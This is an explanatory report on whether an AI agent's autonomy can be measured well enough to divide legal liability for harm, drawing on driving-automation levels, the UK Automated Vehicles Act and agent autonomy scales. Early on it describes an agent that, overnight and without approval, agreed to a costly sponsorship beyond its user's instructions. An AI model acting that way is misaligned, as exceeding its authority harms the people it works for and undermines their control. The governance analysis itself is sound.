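# Can an AI system's degree of autonomy be measured well enough to apportion responsibility for harm?

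## What autonomy and responsibility mean, and what a measure would have to do

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without human direction or intervention. How to measure it has become a practical question with the spread of general-purpose agents. These are AI systems that use tools (a browser, an email account, a payment system) to pursue many kinds of goals rather than one fixed task such as driving. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks or supervises it. When the agent causes harm, each of them may cite how independently it acted. If that independence could be measured as speed can, a court could perhaps use the measurement to divide the damages, and a regulator could use it to set duties before any harm occurs.

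Suppose a bookkeeping firm, the deployer, uses an office agent to pay its clients' suppliers. The user is the person at the firm who approves payments before they go out. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. (A human on the loop only watches, and can step in to stop an action.) A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has new bank details. The agent accepts it and queues the payment, the user clicks "approve", and $100,000 of a client's money goes to the fraudster. Nobody finds the fraudster, and the client sues the developer, the firm and the user.

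The example is invented, but *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar real incident. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, without anyone's approval, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which went beyond Heyneman's instructions. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

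### Autonomy, automation, agency and capability

Automation is the broadest of these terms. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use it to mean that a machine does all or part of a task that a person did or could have done. A script that pays the rent on the first of every month is automation, but it has almost no autonomy because it makes no choices. Douer and Meyer reserve "autonomous" for systems that take in information from an unpredictable environment, analyze it, decide and act, with little or no human supervision.

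Agency is harder because the word has two meanings here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends largely on its tools. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the common-law definition of agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. The two meanings are nearly opposite, because an agent in the legal sense is under control by definition.

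In the invoice case, whether a person must approve the transfer is a question of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as part of agency, because it depends on the action and not on who authorized it. A payment the bank cannot reverse can do more damage than a reversible one made at the same level of autonomy.

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how it is supervised. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives agents one rating for what they can do and another for what they may do, and the first informs the second but doesn't determine it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so most existing scores don't measure autonomy itself.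 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, conclude that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy.

### Role, cause, blame and liability

Douer and Meyer distinguish role, causal, moral and legal responsibility. In the invoice case, the user has role responsibility for the payment because checking payments is their job. Causal responsibility is how much the user's conduct contributed to the loss. Moral responsibility is whether the user deserves blame, and legal responsibility is whether a court will make the user pay.

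A person's role and their causal contribution can differ greatly. Suppose the user sees only the agent's one-line summary ("supplier matched, amount as expected") and has no separate way to check the bank details. The user's role is unchanged, but almost anyone in it would have clicked "approve", so their causal contribution is small. Douer and Meyer explain that a person with the duty may have little influence because they lack the authority to act, the system is too opaque to supervise, or chance factors leave the outcome much the same whatever they do. They warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame when the system fails.

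Autonomy bears most directly on causal responsibility. Converting causal responsibility into a sum of money takes further steps, and choosing a scale comes before all of them.

### Why a rank of 4 is not twice a rank of 2

Numbers can carry very different amounts of information. On a scale of categories they are only names: calling coding agents type 1 and shopping agents type 2 puts neither above the other. Ordered ranks add a sequence but leave the size of the steps unknown. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero, and a ratio scale has both, so that "twice as much" means something. Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, illustrates the difference with temperature. An object at 70 degrees Celsius looks twice as hot as one at 35, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 158 and 95, and the doubling has vanished. (Edelman's footnote prints 85 for the lower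 figure, a slip.)

Levels of autonomy are ranks. Feng and colleagues define five by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. An agent whose user approves its actions is at level 4 and an agent whose user collaborates with it is at level 2. The first is more autonomous, but that doesn't mean it is twice as autonomous.

Averaging ranks produces a score that depends on how the ranks are numbered. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and takes the mean. For behavior during a task, a companion system named Airi scores 3.71 and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scores 2.29, which makes Airi look 1.6 times as autonomous. If the ranks are renumbered 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the systems stay in the same order on every dimension, but the means become 6.86 and 3.14 and the ratio rises to 2.2. The definitions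 of the levels give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

A regulator may only need to rank agents by autonomy. A rule such as "any agent at level 4 or above must have a payment limit" works if people agree on which agents reach level 4. Splitting damages by percentage requires more than ranks. To make one party pay two-thirds and another one-third, somebody must show that the first contributed twice as much as the second, which requires a ratio scale that covers both parties.

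Often there is no such common scale even for ordinary carelessness. Edelman compares two drivers, one speeding and one turning without a signal, with a landlord who botched an asbestos removal and a tenant who smokes. A jury can roughly place both drivers on a scale of safe driving. No scale holds both asbestos work and cigarettes. Edelman's way around this is to express each party's shortfall as a fraction of the care that party owed, and then to compare the fractions. Write x* for the care that party A owed and Δx for A's shortfall, with y* and Δy for party B. A's share is then

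(Δx/x*) ÷ (Δx/x* + Δy/y*).

Suppose the bookkeeping firm should have phoned suppliers to check ten changes of bank details but checked only five, while the developer should have run 200 fraud tests but ran only 150. The firm fell short by 50 percent and the developer by 25 percent, so the firm bears two-thirds of their combined responsibility. Calls and tests can be compared this way because each shortfall is a percentage of what that party should have done. But each party's scale still needs a true zero, so the method doesn't work with ranks, for which "half" and "twice" have no meaning.

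A further problem is that the quantities in Edelman's formula describe what people did, while an autonomy score describes the machine. Even a perfect ratio-scale score for the office agent would be one number, and the court needs three shares, so somebody would still have to supply a rule for converting the score into shares.

### How courts divide damages

Under comparative fault, each party's share of the damages follows its share of the fault. Edelman counted forty-six American states with some version of the rule. On a verdict form that Colorado's highest court approved, the jury decides whether each party was negligent and whether that negligence was a proximate cause of the loss. The jury then assigns each side a percentage of the combined negligence. Edelman complains that jurors get almost no guidance on how to set these percentages.

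The American Law Institute's *Torts: Apportionment of Liability* gives the fullest guidance. It is part of the Restatement (Third), a summary of American law that judges often follow although it does not bind them. Section 8, which Edelman reproduces, lists two factors. The first is the nature of the person's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. According to the official comment, this strength depends on how attenuated the connection is, on timing, and on how the risks created compare with the harm that followed.

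The list does not include autonomy or anything much like it. Facts about autonomy could still be relevant under either heading, but their effects may conflict. Letting an agent move clients' money with little supervision is risk-creating conduct, and doing so knowingly is worse, so these facts raise the firm's share. But the more the agent chose for itself, the more easily the firm can argue that its own connection to the loss is weak, which would lower its share. The jury could not tell from a score that rose with autonomy which effect was larger.

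A recent California law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. It still allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so autonomy is not a complete defense, but the facts behind it can affect how responsibility is divided. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) includes autonomy among the five factors of a proposed legal test. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes that factor as "the gap between what a human directed and what the system did". No court has adopted the test, and it is meant to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, not how to divide responsibility.

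Only people and companies share liability for harm, whatever the AI system contributed to it. For example, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on liability for AI harms starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, according to HSF Kramer's summary of the consultation.

Suppose the jury in the invoice case assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the deployer, 50 percent to the user and none to the client. A second set of rules determines what each pays. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the client may collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can seek contribution from the others. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's fault, most often an employer for an employee.

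| Rule and circumstances | Developer (20%) | Deployer (30%) | User (50%) | Client's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several; all can pay | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Several; user has no money | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several; all can pay, after contribution | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; user has no money | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
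| Joint and several; only the developer has money | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Several, plus vicarious liability for the user as an employee | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 if the employer pays | $0 |
| Strict liability on the developer alone | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer's fault is 20 percent in every row, but the amount it owes ranges from $20,000 to $100,000. The choice of rule and the user's ability to pay could easily matter more to the developer than any plausible improvement in measuring the agent's autonomy.

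States differ a good deal on these rules, and the Restatement sets out five alternative tracks instead of recommending one. Tennessee has abolished joint and several liability, according to the American Tort Reform Association's list, *Joint and Several Liability*. South Dakota caps the liability of a party with less than half the fault at twice its share, which would be $40,000 for the developer. California makes defendants only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. A California appeal court, in a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, said this was meant to stop a barely culpable defendant from paying for a more culpable one who has become insolvent. The invoice loss is purely economic, so the California rule would not protect the developer.

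Strict liability is the least realistic row for this example, because American product liability ordinarily covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. The American Law Institute's current project on AI liability is similarly limited to bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The row shows what would happen if a legislature extended the rule to cover such loss.

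Small errors in the percentages can also have large effects. Suppose the stolen $100,000 had been the firm's own, and the firm sued the developer. A court would ordinarily count the employee's fault against the employer, which would bring the firm's share to 80 percent. The firm would recover $20,000 in a state with pure comparative fault. In Colorado it would recover nothing, because a plaintiff with half the fault or more cannot recover there. Raising a plaintiff's share from 49 to 50 percent in Colorado would therefore reduce its recovery from $51,000 to zero.

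### Four tests for a measure

A measure of autonomy can help apportion responsibility for harm only if raters agree on the result, it describes the event in dispute, it bears on responsibility, and the parties cannot easily manipulate it.

Agreement is the easiest to check. Statisticians use kappa, which discounts the agreement raters would reach by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. If two raters agree on 80 agents out of 100 where chance alone would give 50, kappa is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.6. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that the ordinary versions treat a disagreement of one step on a ranked scale as severely as a disagreement of four, so levels of autonomy need a version that accounts for distance. A regulator's threshold is an exception, because all that matters is which side of it a system falls on. If a duty begins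 at level 4, two raters who choose 3 and 4 are only one step apart but disagree about whether the duty applies. Agreement on Presgraves's scale cannot be checked yet, because one person did all the ratings.

A measure has to describe the event itself, which is easy to overlook. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. But on the afternoon the client lost the money, the firm may have switched off approval for invoices from known suppliers, or the user may have gone home and left a colleague's account logged in. A rating based on the product's documentation would be the same whether or not either had happened.

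A measure can be reliable and describe the event accurately but still be irrelevant to responsibility, as the number of tool calls per hour probably would be. Yao lists the factors tort law already considers in such cases: control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability, and departure from the assigned task. A measure of autonomy is relevant to responsibility to the extent that it provides information about these factors and a particular party's part in them.

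Scores could be manipulated because the parties who would gain from a low or high score are mostly the ones who configure the agent and keep its records. The bookkeeping firm could lower its agent's official level by adding an approval button. If the user then had 300 payments a day to approve and a few seconds for each, the button would barely change who controls the money, but the firm could blame the user. In a plainer version of the problem, Presgraves discloses that the only rater also built Airi, the system with the highest score.

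## The view that levels of autonomy can assign liability

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a machine comes from the car industry. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels by what the human still has to do. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current text jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The scale is appealing for assigning liability because, if everyone knows before an accident who is supposed to be watching the road, it seems much easier to decide who should pay when nobody was watching.

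### The six levels of driving automation

Either the driver or the system must steer and control the speed, and one of them must watch the road and react to what happens on it. When the system fails or reaches its limits, someone or something must take over, which J3016 calls the fallback. Most features also have an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which they are designed to work.

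| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when needed | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | User, when the car asks | Limited |
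| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed but doesn't steer, is Level 1. A Level 2 system controls both speed and steering, but the driver must supervise it and step in at once when necessary. The human's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 feature for slow freeway traffic also monitors the road, so the person in the driver's seat can stop supervising. That person must still be ready to take over when the car signals them to, and must notice an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension, even without a signal.

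At Level 4 the person is a passenger. If a car using a Level 4 highway feature nears the end of the freeway while the passenger is asleep, the car has to stop somewhere safe, such as the shoulder. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver would have to.

The levels apply to individual features of a car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. The levels also cover only the moment-to-moment task of driving, which excludes choosing the destination and when to travel. SAE treats those as the user's decisions.

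### A level records what the maker intended

SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. The maker assigns the level based on its knowledge of the design. The level reflects what the maker intends the human and the system to do, regardless of what they actually do. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a car driving itself at Level 3 still counts as the person ready to take over. A Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 during road tests, even if an employee has to watch it constantly and intervene.

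The test driver is a difficult case for the view that levels can settle liability. If the car hit someone, its level would suggest that the test driver was a passenger, even though the driver was employed to prevent such collisions.

SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", but it lists addressing questions about the scope of laws and regulations among the standard's purposes. These positions are consistent because a legislature can use Level 3 to define which vehicles a statute covers without deciding that the occupant of a Level 3 car owes no damages.

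SAE treats the level numbers as names ("nominal, rather than ordinal") and rules out fractions such as 2.5. The levels do form an order in the narrow sense that the system takes on more of the driving as the level rises, but that order does not show how sophisticated the technology is. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology. SAE explains that it combined the division of roles and the operating conditions into one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature between Levels 1 and 4 has to include its operational design domain as well as its level.

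SAE also avoids the word "autonomous" because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. It discourages "control" too, because lawyers and engineers use the word differently. So by SAE's own account, the usual model for levels of autonomy is neither a measurement nor a scale of autonomy. SAE International's catalog dates the text to April 30, 2021, and lists no later revision.

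The maker assigns the level, which does little harm while the level is only a description. But if the level decided who paid, a maker could escape liability by calling its feature Level 2 and telling the driver to watch the road. SAE notes that makers may set the limits of a design domain for business reasons, including risk management.

### How the UK moves responsibility away from the driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) starts from a self-driving test, which a vehicle either passes or fails, instead of leaving the choice to the maker. To pass, a vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

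The test depends on both the designer's intention and the transport secretary's decision about whether the vehicle is capable. The secretary authorizes the vehicle for particular places and circumstances. If a vehicle has several such features, the authorization must describe how each one turns on and off clearly enough to establish which was on at any moment.

Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes this entity as responsible for how the vehicle drives and gives the manufacturer as an example. The government must also aim to ensure that the entity is in good financial standing, which matters because a victim can collect only from a party with money.

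The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", which the law firm Browne Jacobson defines in summary as someone who is in a position to control an authorized vehicle but is not controlling it while the feature is on. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, so they commit no offense if it jumps a red light by itself.

UK Parliament set limits on this immunity to deal with changes of control. The car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over within a set time. Until then, the car should keep driving safely and the user-in-charge keeps the immunity. After that they lose it, whether or not they have taken the wheel. But the car should also cope safely if nobody responds, and the immunity still covers an offense that results from its failure to do so. The user-in-charge remains responsible for unpaid tolls, for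 leaving the car somewhere illegal, and for offenses committed after tampering with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorized to. Setting off when the car is in an obviously dangerous state is a separate offense.

Some features will need no user-in-charge. For journeys that use them, the government may license an operator, which would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

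The immunity is in the part of the Act on criminal liability, and it doesn't divide damages. In civil law, Shoosmiths explains, an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, confirmed the role of insurers in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. An insurer can pay the victim before anyone works out how to divide responsibility between the person in the car and the company behind it.

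These rules have not yet applied to any journey, because the transport secretary cannot authorize a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June that the government expects to submit that statement for approval in 2027. The consultation document, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to hold vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details of authorization to a later consultation. It also leaves the handover back to the user-in-charge to other regulations, although responsibility would pass from the company to the person at that moment.

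A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that London's first robotaxi service, which offers Wayve's cars through Uber, had not used the scheme. The cars have private hire licenses, so the law requires a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. Licensed drivers were still in the London cars on November 1, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Nobody has yet been a user-in-charge, so no court can have tested the immunity.

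### The Act has a threshold and no scale

The UK's self-driving test has only one dividing line, though people who want an autonomy scale for AI agents often look to the UK. A vehicle fails if the driver has to monitor the road, whether its system steers for ten seconds or for most of the journey, and the driver is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that nobody has to monitor can pass if it is safe and legal, and responsibility then shifts away from the driver.

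The Act then separates features that need a user-in-charge from features that don't. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the official notes, which describe a user-in-charge feature as one that can drive itself for only part of a journey. While it is on, it has to pass the same test as a feature that drives the whole way, so the distinction is not a second step on a scale of autonomy.

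SAE's levels don't match this threshold neatly. Levels 1 and 2 fall below it because the driver watches the road, and a safe Level 4 or 5 feature falls above it. Level 3 could fall on either side. J3016 lets a Level 3 feature rely on the human to take over, whereas the transport secretary has to aim for vehicles that cope safely when the human doesn't respond to a demand. A Level 3 car that simply switched itself off would not meet the threshold, but one that stopped in its lane and turned on its hazard lights might, depending on the road.

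A single threshold is also easier to administer than a scale. The regulator makes one yes-or-no finding, before an accident gives anyone a reason to dispute it. A five-level scale has four boundaries, and the parties could dispute any of them after an accident.

### The case for giving agents levels

In *Levels of Autonomy*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed an "autonomy scale" for AI agents to help structure legal discussion of who should be liable. They drew on the rules for autonomous vehicles, analyzed how the main concepts of tort liability might apply to agents, and used the UK Act to illustrate how a scale could work. They described the analysis as preliminary.

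A good reason to assign liability by level of autonomy is that it puts responsibility on whoever was in the best position to prevent the harm. Someone who writes every email and only takes suggestions from an agent can catch its mistakes, unlike someone who can only read a log afterwards. Everyone also knows in advance what they would be liable for, so they can set prices and buy insurance. A court could look at what the product left for the user to do, instead of having to reconstruct how an opaque model reached its decision.

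Levels could also protect users from becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for machines they could barely influence. UK Parliament addressed this problem in section 49 of the Act, which doesn't attribute the car's behavior to the user-in-charge when they didn't cause it, but still treats them as the driver for other purposes. A similar rule could protect an office worker who has a few seconds to check each of 300 payments.

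The five roles that Feng and colleagues define suit this purpose well because each has particular means of control. The operator at level 1 makes the plan, and the agent acts only when asked. The collaborator at level 2 can edit the agent's work and take it over at any time. The consultant at level 3 can pause the agent and request changes but may not be able to do the work directly. The approver at level 4 deals only with obstacles the agent can't get past, such as a missing password, and with consequential actions that need a sign-off. The observer at level 5 can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

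Feng and colleagues also propose a check on developers who might choose whichever level suits them. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The body would run private tests, and testers could estimate the level by recording how much help the agent needs from a person standing by. If satisfied, the body would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The certificates are meant for assessing risks and building systems out of several agents, not for dividing damages. But they would provide an outsider's finding before any harm occurs, which J3016 does not.

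### Both schemes applied to the office agent

A simple liability scale could have five levels. The user would be liable for harm at levels 1 and 2, the user and the developer would share liability at levels 3 and 4, and the developer would be liable at level 5. The table applies this scale to five ways the bookkeeping firm might set up its agent, using Feng and colleagues' roles as the levels. The last column applies a threshold modeled on the UK Act, with payments in place of driving.

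| How the firm uses the agent | User's role and level | Liability scale | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User enters each payment and asks the agent to look things up | Operator, 1 | User | User |
| User and agent split the invoices, and the user can edit the agent's work | Collaborator, 2 | User | User |
| Agent runs the payments and consults the user about doubtful ones | Consultant, 3 | Shared | Depends on whether the user must watch the other payments |
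| Agent prepares each payment and the user approves it | Approver, 4 | Shared | User |
| Agent pays without approval and the user can only read the log or switch it off | Observer, 5 | Developer | Developer, if a regulator has authorized such payments |

In the original case the user approves each payment, so the agent is at level 4 and liability is shared. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out the firm, which chose the agent and decided how many payments one employee would check. As the user's employer, the firm would probably have to pay the user's share, but its own decisions would not affect how liability is divided.

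The bottom row produces a worse result, because the firm can owe less by giving up its chance to catch the fraud. Suppose the firm switches off approval for familiar suppliers to save time, and the fraudulent invoice goes straight through. The agent was at level 5 for that payment, so the scale moves the entire $100,000 to the developer because of the firm's choice.

The threshold gives a poor result in the fourth row, where it puts the whole loss on a user who may have had no way to check the bank details. It gives a better result in the bottom row. Suppose a regulator had authorized the agent to pay known suppliers without approval as long as their bank details had not changed. The fraudulent invoice had new details, so the agent should have stopped and asked for a decision, much as a car issues a transition demand. It didn't, so the developer, who is in the position of the self-driving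 entity, is responsible for the payment. If the firm had tampered with the agent to make it pay changed accounts, the firm would be responsible. Both conclusions depend on the list of authorized circumstances, and measuring autonomy more accurately, for example by establishing whether the agent was at level 4 or level 5, would not change them.

Supporters of a scale can account for the firm by borrowing more from the Act. An operator licensed for journeys without a user-in-charge has to detect problems and respond to them, which is close to what a business should do when it runs an agent unsupervised. With approval switched off, the developer would be responsible for how the agent pays and the firm for how it monitors the payments. Both would have known this beforehand and had to show that they could pay damages. I find this the most promising version of the proposal, but it assigns responsibility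 by each party's duties and hardly uses the agent's level.

### An agent has no equivalent of the driving task

Every level in J3016 refers to the same task, driving, whereas an agent's task is whatever the user types in. The same agent may draft a letter under close supervision and then reorganize a shared folder with none. SAE allows one car to have features at several levels, but each feature is a distinct product with its own design domain. The boundaries between an agent's activities are seldom that clear.

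J3016 also leaves out the choice of goals, the kind of decision that matters most for agents. A driving system works out how to reach a destination that a person has chosen. The office agent moved the money competently but chose the wrong account. The Davos agent also carried out its plan without trouble, and the harm came from its choice to commit Heyneman to a sponsorship. A scale that assumes a person has chosen the goal will miss many of the worst errors made by agents that can choose intermediate goals for themselves.

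Setting a threshold is difficult for a related reason, because somebody has to define adequate performance. For driving, the UK government can draw on a century of experience with human drivers. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on the proficiency needed to start training as an examiner. Even so, the UK government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. One could write a comparable standard for paying invoices, but not for everything a user might ask a general-purpose agent to do.

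The best reply is to assign levels to an agent's uses instead of to the agent itself. A firm can restrict its agent to paying listed suppliers, up to a fixed amount, from one account, and those limits would serve as an operational design domain. Feng and colleagues already tie each certificate to a set of tools and an environment. This would work for payments, and probably for other routine jobs where a mistake is easy to define. The law would need a default rule to cover the open-ended assignments that make general-purpose agents attractive. It could, for example, hold whoever took the agent outside its certified uses responsible for any harm that followed.

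### Permissions can change in the middle of a task

A driving feature is either on or off, but an agent's permissions change more gradually and more often. A user may start the day by approving each payment, then allow all payments to one supplier, and later connect a new banking tool. Feng and colleagues recognize that a new tool or environment can change how an agent interacts with its user and so invalidate its certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, although the process could be quicker for a minor change. That might suit a software update, but a user who needs a new tool within the hour isn't going to wait for a new certificate.

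There are practical answers to this. A certificate sets a maximum, so a user who adds more approvals doesn't breach it. The developer could block any setting that would take the agent above its certified level, and could record who made each change and when. A court could then find out what the settings were when the money left. It could also find out who had changed them, which would probably help it more than knowing the level.

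The certificate alone would not be enough to assign liability, because an agent certified for level 4 may have been working at level 2 when the harm occurred. A record of the settings also doesn't show whether the user read the invoice before clicking "approve". Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the unsolved problems of level 4, and crashes involving driver assistance raise the same problem.

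Their definition of a user includes other AI agents. If the firm's scheduling agent instructs the payment agent and approves its work, the payment agent is still at level 4, even though no person has approved anything. A liability rule based on the user's role would therefore have to trace the chain of instructions back to a person or a company.

### The scale gives a direction but no percentages

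Liability at levels 3 and 4 could be shared in almost any proportion, and the definitions of the roles give no reason to prefer one over another. One legislature might set the user's share at 90 percent at level 3 and 80 percent at level 4, while another might choose 40 and 20 percent. Both schedules lower the user's share as the agent's autonomy rises, but in the invoice case, at level 4, the user would owe $80,000 under the first and $20,000 under the second.

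Both schedules also drop sharply at the top. Under the first, reclassifying the agent from level 4 to level 5 would save the user $80,000. Feng and colleagues give a reason to be uneasy about this. They argue that an agent that needs only a user's simple approval to earn revenue carries similar risks to one that can earn it alone.

Supporters can fairly answer that juries already assign percentages of fault without a formula. A level of autonomy could give jurors a starting point, which they would adjust for an ignored warning or a skipped check. This might make verdicts more consistent, though the starting point would be a policy choice rather than a measurement.

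A more modest use for levels, suggested by the UK Act, is to decide who has to prove what. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and, ordinarily, that the time for taking over had not run out after a valid demand. A defendant who instead blames the car for failing to cope safely needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Something similar could work for agents in civil cases. The developer might have to prove at level 5 that the firm had misused the agent, while the user might have to prove at level 2 that the error was impossible to spot. Such a rule would require agreement about the level but would not convert it into percentages of responsibility, which the jury would still choose.

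### Level 4 does not mean the same thing on every scale

Carmakers and legislators can at least refer to the same standard, but researchers who study AI agents have not agreed on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium from September 2026, treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and consistency over time. It quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes models that direct their own processes and use of tools. An agent that needs approval for every step arguably fails OpenAI's definition but meets Anthropic's.

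The ways of rating agents vary as much. Feng and colleagues use five roles, Soder and colleagues propose a scale, Presgraves uses seven dimensions, and *Separating Capability from Permission* gives paired ratings for capability and permission. These schemes have no common unit, and they don't all rate the same thing, since some rate the user's role and others rate the system.

The differences between the scales could decide a case. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the office agent is at level 4 because the user approves its payments. Someone applying J3016's levels to the same arrangement would place it at Level 2 if the user is supposed to check everything, or at Level 3 if the user only responds when asked. At Level 4 in J3016, the human is a passenger and doesn't have to do anything. A contract that made the user responsible "below level 4" would therefore hold the bookkeeping firm's employee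 responsible under J3016's levels but not under Feng and colleagues'.

Users may not know their role. The compendium cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. UK law requires the government to aim for transition demands that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive, including people with disabilities. A liability scale for agents would need a similar rule, because it is hard to justify holding people liable for neglecting a job they didn't know they had.

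Supporters can point out that automated driving once lacked a common vocabulary too. SAE first issued J3016 in 2014 and has revised it since, and a standards body could do the same for agents. Even if everyone agreed on what "level 4" means, they would still have to settle who decides whether a particular agent is at that level. For cars, SAE still leaves that decision to the manufacturer.

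## The view that an agent's autonomy can be scored from its code and its use

A court that doesn't want to rely on the maker's description of an agent could ask an expert to examine the agent itself. The agent's permissions are written in code, which experts for both sides can read months after the harm. Most agents also keep a log of what they did. If experts could turn the code and logs into a score they all accepted, a jury would at least start from a number that neither party had picked for itself.

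Researchers have tried to score an agent's autonomy by reading its code, testing how much help it needs, and studying how people use agents at work.

### Reading the settings in the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, grade an agent without running it, by inspecting the orchestration code that passes messages between the language model, its tools and the user. This costs less than watching the agent work, and the agent can't cause harm during the test. They focus on "decision autonomy", an AI system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, but they also grade how much impact its actions could have. They hope that measuring autonomy will help to clarify liability between users and developers.

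The method is built around AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. A rater grades five attributes, mainly by searching the code for particular settings. One setting controls whether the agent runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer that keeps the agent from altering the rest.

| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
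| Actions | Permission to run code | Turned off | Turned off, but the agent can call preset tools | Not turned off |
| Environment | Container and browser settings | Container, no browser set up | Container with a browser | No container |
| Orchestration | Limit on rounds or automatic replies | One at most | More than one | No limit set |
| Human in the loop | When the agent asks for human input | Always | Only about when to stop, or a mixture | Never |
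| Observability | Logs and displays | Display for the user | Logs only | Neither |

AutoGen lets an agent run code unless the developer writes a line to prevent it, so an agent can get the highest grade for actions simply because that line is missing. The default environment is the safer option, a container. Most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected kept the framework's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the container. If an agent built that way damaged a customer's files, the code would show that the application's developer had removed a protection that the framework's developer had supplied. That one setting would be useful evidence for dividing responsibility, whatever grades the agent received.

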